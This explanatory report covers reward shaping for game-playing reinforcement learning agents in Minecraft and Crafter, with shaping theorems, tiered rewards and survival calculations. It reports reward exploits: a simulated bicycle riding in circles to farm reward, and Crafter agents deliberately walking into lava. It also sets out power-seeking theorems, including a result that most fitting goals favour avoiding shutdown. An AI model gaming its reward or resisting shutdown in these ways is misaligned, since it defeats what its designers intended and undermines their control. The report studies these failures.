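# Reward shaping and the emergence of unintended skills in open-ended game environments

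## Rewards, open-ended games and skills that no reward pays for

Reward shaping is the practice of rewarding a learning program for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. Designers of game-playing agents shape rewards because the goals they care about often lie thousands of actions away, and an agent that receives nothing until the end has very little to learn from. The added rewards can also affect behaviour they do not directly target. An agent may pick up skills that were never rewarded, or it may collect the rewards in a way its designer would never have wanted.

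An agent in the video game Minecraft might be rewarded only for collecting items, with one point for wood and more for iron. The agent gets hungry and monsters come out at night, but it earns nothing for eating or finding shelter. A simple argument suggests that it should still learn to eat and to hide when it gets dark, since a dead agent collects no iron, and researchers have tried the experiment. The argument is less secure than it looks, but explaining where it might fail requires some vocabulary and some knowledge of the game.

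### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that is usually zero. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and here it is always a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a planned sequence of lessons. The agent receives a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels, a count of every item it carries, the most it has held of each item so far, the tool in its hand, and its levels of health, hunger and breath. It acts twenty times a second, and an episode ends when it dies or after 36,000 steps (half an hour).

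What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. Hafner and colleagues set it to 0.997. Powers of 0.997 shrink quickly, so a reward 333 steps away, about 17 seconds of play, retains a little over a third of its value, and one a minute away retains less than 3 per cent.

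A new policy acts more or less at random. The training procedure then compares the return that followed each action with the return that a second network, the critic, had predicted. If things went better than predicted, the action becomes more likely in similar situations, and if they went worse it becomes less likely. (DreamerV3 does this on imagined play, which it generates from a learned model of the game, but the principle is the same.)

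This kind of procedure can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs occasionally, so the agent has to explore by trying actions whose value it does not yet know. Random exploration does badly in Minecraft, and how hard a skill is to find by chance depends partly on the controls. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) had their agents play through the ordinary mouse and keyboard, where an agent already facing a tree still needs 60 attack actions in a row to get one wooden log. They calculated that a naive random policy would do this with probability one half to the power of 60, or about one in a billion billion. Hafner and colleagues made blocks easier to break for this reason.

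Baker and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a pretrained policy. They first trained a network to imitate the human players in about 70,000 hours of online video, then applied reinforcement learning.

### The rules of Minecraft that matter

Minecraft is a world of one-metre blocks that a player can break, carry and place elsewhere. The player starts with nothing, and what they can do next depends on the tools they have. With bare hands, they can take logs from a tree. They can turn the logs into planks, and the planks into sticks and a crafting table, which they need to make a wooden pickaxe. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an entry in a Minecraft competition for learning agents, notes that the order is strict and that an agent cannot, for example, dig cobblestone before it has crafted the wooden pickaxe. The player uses cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, mines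 iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelts the ore into ingots in the furnace, and makes an iron pickaxe, which can break diamond ore. With diamonds and sticks, the player can make a diamond pickaxe.

This order of dependence is the game's tech tree. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) count 371 distinct items in the whole tree in *MineRL*, a collection of recorded human play with matching training tasks. The branch that leads to diamonds is a small part of the tree. Baker and colleagues timed proficient human players along this branch. The median player needed 50 seconds (about 970 actions) for a crafting table and 2.3 minutes for stone tools. Diamond tools took more than 20 minutes (about 24,000 actions).

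A full day and night in the game also lasts twenty minutes, and a little over eight of those minutes are dark. Hostile creatures such as zombies and skeletons appear in the dark, on the surface at night and in caves at any hour. Diamonds lie deep underground, so miners can meet these creatures even during the day. A player can fight, run, or wall itself in with a few blocks.

Hunger works more slowly, through a bar that drains with time and activity and refills when the player eats. A starving player loses health but, according to the games site Game Rant, can die of hunger alone only on Hard difficulty. On easier settings, a hungry player still stops regaining health and can't sprint once the hunger bar falls below a certain level.

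In ordinary play, a player who dies loses the items they were carrying, then reappears and continues. Training environments are usually harsher. In the one that Hafner and colleagues built, death ends the episode, and the next begins in a new, randomly generated world. A shelter from one episode is therefore gone in the next, and only the habit of building one could carry over, through the policy. Episode length affects how much darkness the agent sees. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a diamond task that lasts at most fifteen minutes. An episode of that length that begins at dawn includes about four minutes of darkness, while a half-hour episode with the same start includes a whole night and the following day.

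### Ways of paying for progress

The simplest reward is given only for reaching the goal. In the item tasks that Guss and colleagues first published, the agent receives one point when it obtains the required item, and the episode ends. Another of their tasks, walking to a target 64 metres away, has two versions. The first gives one point on arrival, and the second gives a reward in proportion to the distance covered towards the target. The second version is the simplest form of reward shaping.

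For items, designers more often use a tiered reward, which gives a set amount for each level. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) lists the standard rewards for the diamond task: 1 for a log, 2 for planks, 4 each for sticks and a crafting table, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 32 for a stone pickaxe and 256 for an iron pickaxe. The amounts rise steeply so that an agent with wood still has good reason to seek iron. Hafner and colleagues dropped the scaling and gave one point for each of twelve items, from log to diamond.

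The size of a reward may matter less than how often the agent can receive it. An agent receives a milestone reward only the first time, or the first few times, it reaches a listed step in an episode. Both the standard diamond task and the version by Hafner and colleagues work this way. *Forgetful Experience Replay* also describes a variant for the iron pickaxe task that rewards the agent every time it obtains an item. An agent that chops ten logs and then stands still gets one point in the milestone version and ten in this variant. The scheme in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks* falls between the two, rewarding each needed item until the agent has as many as the next tool requires.

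Two other methods leave the task rewards unchanged. A curriculum decides which task the agent trains on next, for instance collecting wood until it succeeds reliably, then stone, then iron. An exploration bonus rewards novelty regardless of the task, for example by giving a small reward each time the agent walks on new ground.

*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes 1,581 Minecraft tasks whose success a program can check, but it provides step-by-step shaping rewards for only a small subset of them, because careful ones take a lot of work to design. Designers could avoid some of this work if agents learned some skills while being rewarded for others.

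### What "open-ended" means

Fan and colleagues call Minecraft suitable for open-ended research because the game defines no specific reward to maximise and no fixed storyline to follow. People who train game agents usually use "open-ended" in a similar sense, to describe a world with very many possible goals and no single end state, usually generated afresh for each episode. Guss and colleagues similarly write that Minecraft players develop their own subgoals.

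Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of open-endedness. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), Sigaud and colleagues propose that an observer should consider a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something new to that observer. Such a process must run forever, so a single half-hour episode does not qualify, though an endless series of new worlds might.

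*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. The products are novel if they become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, and learnable if an observer who has seen more of them predicts better. A television showing static isn't open-ended, because once the observer has learned that the picture is uniform noise, nothing further is novel. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts this definition but acknowledges that many current systems lie somewhere between a static model and a fully open-ended agent.

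In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) reject both proposals. They write that the field has no coherent definition of open-endedness, and that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They define open-endedness in terms of reward instead. Their measure, the bit-equivalent, is the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep its bit-equivalent growing in proportion to time. They show that several textbook problems fail this test and construct one that passes. So far, the definition covers only bandit problems, in which actions don't affect later situations, so it doesn't apply to Minecraft, where what a player builds stays in the world.

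The outcome of this dispute matters little for the agent that collects items, because the everyday sense already captures the relevant feature. The game allows an enormous range of behaviour, and any reward a designer writes down covers a tiny part of it.

### Unrewarded skills

An unrewarded skill is a behaviour that an agent learns without being directly rewarded for it. This report uses "unintended skill" to mean the same thing, whether or not anyone expected or wanted the skill. Researchers sometimes hope for a skill but deliberately leave it out of the reward to see whether it will appear.

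Whether a skill counts as unrewarded depends on the details of the task and its reward. Fan and colleagues include tasks whose stated goal is to survive for a given number of days, and an agent that learns to hide while training on such a task has learned what its designers asked for. Besides the twelve points for items, the reward used by Hafner and colleagues subtracts 0.01 for each heart of health lost and adds 0.01 for each heart restored. They report that they did not investigate whether this helps. The amounts are tiny, but an agent that learned to dodge zombies under this reward would have received some direct reward for it.

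Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which skills a reward produced. The imitation-trained policy of Baker and colleagues already killed zombies at night, hunted animals and ate berries and mushrooms before it received any reward. If such an agent later eats while training to collect diamonds, the diamond reward may not be the cause. A fair comparison is with the same policy before reward training.

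When night falls, the agent that earns points only for items might dig into a hillside, close the hole behind it, and come out at dawn to mine more iron. Sheltering would be an instrumental skill, one that the agent learns because it helps to collect reward for other things. If the designer gives a point for every log that enters the inventory, a different agent could in principle put a log down, break it, pick it up for another point, and repeat this for the whole episode. That would be an exploit, because it collects the reward as written while defeating what the designer wanted. An agent may well learn nothing new and go on chopping in the dark until a zombie kills it.

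Training strengthens any behavior that raises the return, whether the agent is building a shelter or exploiting a loophole. Only the designer's wishes, which are not part of the calculation, make the shelter welcome and the loophole a failure.

### The argument that such skills should appear

We can expect agents to learn instrumental skills because those skills help them earn reward. An agent that eats can heal, so it lives longer and collects more iron. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of behaviour that leads to more reward, so it ought to raise the probability of eating, even though eating itself earns no reward. The way people play seems to support this. Guss and colleagues observe that players build structures to keep themselves and their stores safe from enemies, and that they farm food so that they can go exploring for other things.

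The argument assumes that the skill increases the agent's reward under the game's particular rules and reward scheme. Food is worth less on a difficulty setting where hunger cannot kill, and even less if the episode ends before hunger has an effect. Shelter is worth little to an agent that has already collected every milestone it can reach. A designer can calculate how much survival is worth under a given reward scheme.

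It also assumes that the agent can find the skill by trial. To eat, the agent must get food, select it and hold down a button until the character has finished. Building a shelter requires it to place several blocks in the right positions, and a wall with a gap may not keep anything out. If the agent never completes the sequence by chance, training has nothing to reinforce, however valuable the finished shelter would be.

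Even when the agent completes a shelter, the training procedure still has to credit the shelter for the rewards that follow. If the agent walls itself in at dusk and goes back to mining at dawn, some 10,000 steps separate building the wall from getting the iron. Episodes also go well or badly because of where the caves happen to be, and the training procedure has to separate the wall's effect from that luck.

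## How shaping changes what is worth learning

A skill that earns no reward by itself is worth learning only if it raises the return from something else. A shaping bonus may therefore change which skills are worth learning, even if it has no obvious connection with them. Some bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, but others replace the designer's goal with a different one. An early experiment with a simulated bicycle shows how easily this can happen.

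### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had an agent learn to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a particular place at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

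*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of university slides, illustrates the problem with a bicycle riding to a goal. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. The designer then adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so a bicycle that shuttles back and forth gains 1 point per round trip, without limit, and eventually outscores one that rides to the goal. Subtracting a further 3 points for every step back fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

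### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the following bonus for a move from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies (those with the highest expected return) unchanged, whatever the rules of the environment. Any other bonus changes the best policy for at least one combination of environment and original reward. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses without this form.

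The proof is mostly a matter of adding up. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the same sum for an episode of $N$ steps. If $U$ is the original return and $U_\Phi$ the return with the bonus, then

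$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The last term depends only on where the agent starts, so no action can affect it. If the run never ends, the middle term shrinks to zero, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The two returns then differ only by a constant that does not depend on the policy (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022). A policy that was five points better than another before the designer added the bonus is still five points better afterwards. This holds for every policy, so the bonus also preserves near-optimal policies, as Klassen notes.

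### What happens when the episode ends

Game episodes end, so the middle term remains, and it depends on the final state, which the agent's actions influence. Grześ gives an example with two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should take the second exit. With the bonus, however, the first exit is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first for any discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.1.

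The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, including when time runs out. The last step then subtracts all the potential the agent has gained. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent passes through it.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, every episode that misses the goal gets the same return, whether the agent nearly arrived or never moved. The paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end, so near misses and hopeless attempts get different returns, but it gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

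### Milestones change the goal

A designer who wants a Minecraft agent to get a diamond might set $\Phi$ to the number of milestones the agent has reached so far in the episode. Without discounting, the bonus is then 1 at each new milestone and 0 at every other step, which is the same as a milestone reward. To leave the goal unchanged, the designer would have to subtract all those points at the end of the episode. The usual Minecraft rewards don't do this, so the agent maximises the diamond reward plus the points for milestones along the way, rather than just its chance of getting a diamond.

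A shaped reward can rank policies differently from a reward for the diamond alone. Suppose an agent earns one point for each of the eleven items that lead to the diamond and one for the diamond itself. A cautious policy always collects the eleven items but never a diamond. A bold policy enters dangerous caves, where it earns all twelve points in half of its episodes and dies with eight in the other half. The cautious policy averages 11 points and the bold one 10. If only the diamond counted, the bold policy would average half a point and the cautious one zero. A clawback that removed the item points from episodes without a diamond would restore that ranking.

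With discounting, an agent that holds $k$ milestones and takes a step without progress receives a bonus of $\gamma k - k$, which is a small penalty. With eleven milestones and the discount factor of 0.997 that Hafner and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.033 points per step. If the agent never makes progress again, the discounted penalties add up to exactly $k$ and cancel the bonuses it received for reaching its milestones.

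With discounting, potential-based shaping gives an agent a small penalty for each step it stays at the same positive potential. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, death cancels the remaining penalties, and an agent with no other reward left to collect does better by dying early. Setting the final potential to zero deducts the outstanding shaping reward at death, so dying is worth the same as living on. An ordinary milestone reward has neither the penalties nor the final deduction, so it doesn't favour early death, but an agent that has collected every milestone within its reach has no further reason to survive.

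A bonus that meets the conditions of the theorem can't make an unrewarded skill, such as building a shelter, worth learning if it wasn't already. A milestone reward can, because it changes the goal. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a diamond gains very little by surviving the night if only diamonds are rewarded, but a good deal if stone tools and iron are rewarded too.

### Learning faster towards the same goal

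A goal-preserving bonus does change how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied algorithms that store a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action. An agent that receives the bonus makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its initial Q-values. For a broad class of policies, the two agents also behave identically. The bonus therefore amounts to a first guess about which states are good that experience can correct.

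Shaping would work best if its potential function were the true optimal value of each state. Klassen explains that the optimal value of every state in the shaped problem would then be zero. The agent would get an immediate penalty for a mistake and none for a correct move, so it would hardly need to look ahead. Designers don't know the true values, but they can approximate them. In one test problem from Ng and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each move goes where the agent intended 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8.

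The original theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many current methods change the bonus during training, for example because novelty wears off, and that the relationship between how fast the bonus changes and how stably the agent learns is unresolved. For exploration bonuses, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the potential form to functions of any set of variables, so a designer can reward novelty without changing the best policy.

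### The Tiered Reward paper

Designers can also ask which rewards would produce good behaviour, instead of preserving an existing reward. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024) do this in *Tiered Reward* for tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid. They divide the states into tiers, from worst to best, and give every state in a tier the same reward. With three tiers, obstacles are at the bottom, goals are at the top, and all other states are in the middle. Reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the task.

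One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and if it does strictly better on one of these measures at some point. If one policy reaches the goal 5 per cent more often than another but also hits obstacles 8 per cent more often, neither dominates. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the designer accepts any such policy.

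Rewards can be in the right order and still favour bad behaviour. *Tiered Reward Functions* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example from a small grid with a discount factor of 0.9. Lava is worth −1, an ordinary square −0.9 and the goal 0, so crossing two ordinary squares gives a lower total reward than stepping into the lava. When Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards with the correct order, 90.5 per cent produced a policy that another policy dominated.

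Their condition for three tiers is

$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

The middle quantity is the return from wandering in the background forever. As long as the goal is better than endless wandering and the obstacle is worse, the best policy under this reward is Pareto-optimal, and the designer doesn't need to know how the environment responds to actions. For more than three tiers, Zhou and colleagues make every reward zero or negative and require that

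$$r_1 < \frac{r_2}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_3}{(1-\gamma)^2} < \dots < \frac{r_k}{(1-\gamma)^{k-1}} \le 0$$

From any tier, the agent then treats all higher tiers as goals and all lower ones as obstacles. The best policy is to climb as fast as possible and avoid falling back. However, the penalties grow quickly in lower tiers. In an illustration with six tiers, the penalty per step is 0.1 in the tier just below the goal, then 2.1, 42.1 and 842.1 in the next three tiers down, and more than 16,000 at the bottom.

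Zhou and colleagues also tested whether such rewards speed up learning. In one grid, the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and its tier depends on how many flags it holds. They compared their reward with a plain penalty of 1 per step and with the same penalty plus a potential-based bonus built from the tiers. The agent learned fastest with their reward. Learning with the potential-based version was orders of magnitude slower than even with the plain penalty, although by the theorem that version had the right goal.

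The cause was the starting estimates, which were all zero. Zero is optimistic when every step carries a penalty, so the agent keeps trying new actions. With negative potentials and discounting, the bonus for staying in the same tier is positive, which removes that optimism and leaves the agent exploring without direction. Starting all estimates at a very high number closed much of the gap, though the tiered reward still performed better. Shaping that preserves the goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent learns it sooner.

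The advantage also appeared in three small mazes where a neural network learned from images. In one, FourRooms, the tiered reward began more slowly than the potential-based version before overtaking it, and results varied widely between runs. Adding tiers usually helped, but in FourRooms using more than five made learning worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how they scaled the rewards. They squeezed all values into the range from −1 to 0 because neural networks train more stably on small rewards, and this left the upper tiers between a millionth and a quadrillionth away from zero. They had already lowered the discount factor to 0.5 to keep the numbers manageable.

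Game designers use "tiered" much more loosely. The rewards of 1, 2, 4 and so on for Minecraft items are positive and given for an event, usually its first occurrence, while a Tiered Reward in the strict sense is a penalty for every step the agent spends in a state. The game rewards also don't depend on the discount factor, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. With twelve items and a discount factor of 0.997, making them fit would require each tier's penalty to be at least 333 times that of the tier above, and the largest penalty would be more than $10^{27}$ times the smallest.

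The two kinds of reward also treat death differently. The strict version places hitting an obstacle in the worst tier and penalises it directly, so avoiding obstacles is a rewarded skill. Without some penalty for dying, an agent that loses points with every step could save points by dying early. In the looser version, an agent that dies loses only the rewards it would have gone on to collect, and the size of that loss depends on the reward values.

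### When a shelter pays for itself

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent earns 1 point per step while it is alive, say from steady mining. Without a shelter, it has a 0.001 chance of dying at each step. A shelter would cut this to 0.0001 but takes 200 steps to build, during which the agent earns nothing and faces the higher risk. The same method works for any other figures.

If the chance of death per step is $p$, the agent is still alive after $t$ steps with probability $(1-p)^t$, and a point at that time is worth $\gamma^t$ today. Adding up the points gives

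$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

For the agent that builds, we use the shelter's lower $p$ in this formula and multiply the result by $(0.999\gamma)^{200}$, because the agent must first survive the building work and all its rewards arrive 200 steps later.

| Discount factor | Return without shelter | Return with shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91 | 11 |
| 0.997 | 250 | 145 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 609 |

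With the same reward and the same world, the shelter is well worth building in the last row and far from worth building in the first. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's choices depend mainly on rewards in roughly the next 100 steps. Its chance of dying in that time is only about one in ten, and the building work alone takes twice as long. The shelter becomes worth building at a discount factor between 0.998 and 0.999. Without discounting, the agent would score about 8,200 points with the shelter and about 1,000 without it.

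The middle row uses the discount factor from the Minecraft agent of Hafner and colleagues. At that setting, a perfect learner facing these odds would be right not to build. But if building took 50 steps instead of 200, the return with a shelter would rise to about 264, slightly more than without one. An agent that doesn't build is therefore weak evidence that learning failed, unless someone has first worked out that building would have increased the return.

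A potential-based bonus with zero potential at death would shift both numbers in a row equally, so the gap between them would stay the same. Replacing the steady reward with rewards for a short list of milestones would change the gap, because surviving longer would then add reward only through the milestones the agent could still reach.

### Why survival is optimal for most goals

There is a more general argument that agents should want to stay alive, one that doesn't depend on a particular reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove it for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Power, in their sense, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging the best achievable return over many possible reward functions $R$:

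$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the optimal value under $R$. The subtraction removes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead agent has a power of 1/2, because it can only receive the reward assigned to death. An agent that can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random rewards.

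Turner and colleagues define what is optimal for "most" goals by reassigning a reward function's rewards to different states in every possible way, then counting how many of the resulting versions make an action optimal. If an agent can end up in any of four places forever, one of which is death, and each has a different reward, death carries the highest reward in a quarter of the versions. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward should therefore avoid death in the other three quarters. With thousands of places to go, the share of versions in which dying is optimal becomes tiny. Their example is Pac-Man, where moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and other moves keep thousands of outcomes available. Staying alive is optimal there under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

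The result about death assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent ignores temporary losses, including the time it takes to build a wall. This criterion can't rank the two choices in the shelter calculation, because both agents eventually die and average zero. Turner and colleagues have a related result that holds at any discount factor, but it requires the options after one action to contain an exact copy of the options after the other, with only the states relabelled. They describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. A choice that delays all reward by 200 steps doesn't obviously meet this requirement, and that delay determined the result of the shelter calculation.

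The theorems all assume finitely many states and an agent that can see which state it is in, but a Minecraft agent sees only what is in front of it. Counting shufflings of the reward also treats every version as equally likely. Real designers don't choose rewards this way, as noted in the paper. A reward for twelve particular items is very unusual among all possible rewards. Once an agent has collected those items, all futures are tied at zero value, which the theorems allow.

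A more basic objection is that the theorems describe optimal policies, and trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues concede this but expect their main conclusions to carry over. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later dropped the requirement of optimality and showed that similar tendencies arise in a wide range of decision-making procedures, as long as changing a procedure's inputs can redirect it towards different outcomes. However, Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the prediction to learned policies only to the extent that they optimise their training reward.

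Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, which may include goals its designers never meant. In the game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, given a high enough discount factor, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit an agent's training behaviour favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation where the agent could shut down, where $n$ is the number of states the agent could reach and keep revisiting.

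Their proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit, and that the new situation leads to no state the agent saw in training. The last assumption doesn't hold for an agent learning to survive nights in Minecraft, because the nights are part of its training. An optimal policy includes building a shelter whenever that increases expected reward. But a trained agent must also discover how to build a shelter and learn that it is useful, and these theorems model neither step.

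## Survival skills from rewards for items and achievements

Only training runs can show whether agents learn survival skills without being rewarded for them. The best-known success is in Crafter, a small two-dimensional game. A direct test in Minecraft, using item rewards, failed.

### How Crafter rewards an agent

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presented Crafter as a simplified Minecraft in which experiments take hours. The player looks down on a grid of 64 by 64 squares with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves, and sees only the nearest few squares in each direction. Every episode has a new world. The tech tree is a slightly shorter version of the branch that leads to diamonds in Minecraft.

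The player's levels of food, water and rest fall over time. Health has a maximum of nine points, and the player starts to lose it once any of these levels reaches zero. Zombies roam the grassland in larger numbers at night, when the player also sees less. Skeletons shoot arrows in the caves, and lava kills the player outright. An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. Hafner notes that in earlier test games a player could often survive by doing nothing, which doesn't work here.

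The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point it loses and earns 0.1 for each one it regains. Death carries no separate penalty. Losing all nine health points lowers the reward by 0.9, slightly less than the agent earns for a single achievement.

Hafner first trained several algorithms for a million steps each. The best was DreamerV2, the predecessor of the algorithm that later found diamonds in Minecraft. It averaged a return of 9.0, compared with 2.1 for random actions and 14.3 for human experts. It drank water in 80 per cent of its episodes but never collected iron.

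### What the agent did after 50 million steps

Hafner then trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps and watched it play. The agent dug tunnel systems and built bridges across lakes. It dodged skeletons' arrows, blocked them with stones, and dug through walls to attack skeletons from the side. At night it hid in caves to avoid zombies, and it also dug its own caves and closed the entrances with stones. Sometimes it planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit.

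An agent that seals itself in a cave at night is doing almost exactly what the survival argument predicts for Minecraft. Hafner published a video of these behaviours but did not count them, so the agent may have sealed itself in on most nights or only on a few. Nobody measured how much longer it lived when it did.

The reward also covers more of this behaviour than it might seem to. The 22 achievements include drinking, eating a cow, eating a ripe plant, waking up, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton and placing a stone, so an agent that drinks once has done what its designer asked for. Only the first drink earns a point, though. An agent that keeps drinking through a long episode does it to protect its health, which is also rewarded directly.

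Building a sealed cave earns only the point for placing the first stone, but it prevents zombie attacks, each of which immediately lowers the agent's reward, and keeps the agent alive to unlock more achievements. The point for waking up probably contributed little, because an agent acting at random earned it in 94 per cent of episodes. Guarding a sapling earns nothing directly, but it helps the agent get the point for eating a ripe plant. Hafner interprets the large plantations as a way to secure a steady food supply, though they might just raise the chance that one plant survives long enough to ripen.

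Hafner's data contain one measured case of a survival skill emerging without any reward for it. He trained two algorithms on novelty alone, with no points for achievements or health, and they drank in about half of their episodes. An agent acting at random drank in 9 per cent. The novelty-seeking agents ate a cow in less than 1 per cent of episodes, hardly more often than the random agent. Drinking takes one action at a lake, which stays in place, while eating a cow takes several hits on a moving animal.

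Crafter also makes survival skills easy to find and to link to the rewards they earn. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) compared how many steps it takes to reach the main resources in Crafter and Minecraft. They used an expert agent's median for Crafter and the figures from Baker and colleagues for Minecraft.

| Resource | Steps in Crafter | Steps in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 9 | 280 |
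| Stone | 32 | 2,050 |
| Iron | 111 | 6,540 |
| Diamond | 712 | 23,975 |

Placing a stone in Crafter takes one action, and a few stones can wall the player in. An agent acting partly at random will sometimes complete a shelter by accident and lose less health that night. Needing so few actions to build a shelter also strengthens the incentive to build one, as in the earlier shelter calculation.

### Agents that walked into lava

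With much longer training, Crafter agents learned to look after themselves and then, in most episodes, killed themselves. The experiments used Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote in *Craftax* to run up to 250 times faster. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, reached 90 per cent of the maximum return in a billion steps.

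In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent for 10 billion steps on the standard reward and then recorded 10,000 episodes. The trained agent ate and drank in nearly every episode and made an iron pickaxe in 97 per cent of them, but 69 per cent of episodes ended with the agent in lava. Half of the episodes lasted 632 steps or fewer, and only five reached the time limit.

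Naderi and colleagues trace this to the reward for health. Hunger and thirst take away health points one at a time, with a penalty of 0.1 each, but stepping into lava ends the episode with no penalty. The agent gets the 0.1 back if it recovers the point, but only later, when discounting makes it worth less. At their discount factor of 0.99, losing a health point now and regaining it 100 steps later is a net loss of about 0.06. Once an agent has no achievements left to collect, staying alive therefore has a negative return, which is worse than the zero return from stepping into lava.

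If only milestones were rewarded, such an agent would gain nothing by staying alive. Crafter also has a small health term that appears to encourage survival, but it makes dying slightly better than surviving.

The recorded episodes fit this explanation. In 72 per cent of the states just before the agent entered lava, its critic predicted a negative return. In 99 per cent, at least one of food, water and energy was at two or below. The agent still had full health in 57 per cent, so it usually died before the losses began.

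Of the episodes without a diamond, 64 per cent also ended in lava, against 78 per cent of those with one, even though an agent without a diamond still had a point to collect. Discounting may explain this as well. At a discount factor of 0.99, a point 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01 now, so losing a single health point in the near future outweighs it. (This is arithmetic from the published settings; Naderi and colleagues do not make the argument.) Some of the deaths may also have been accidents.

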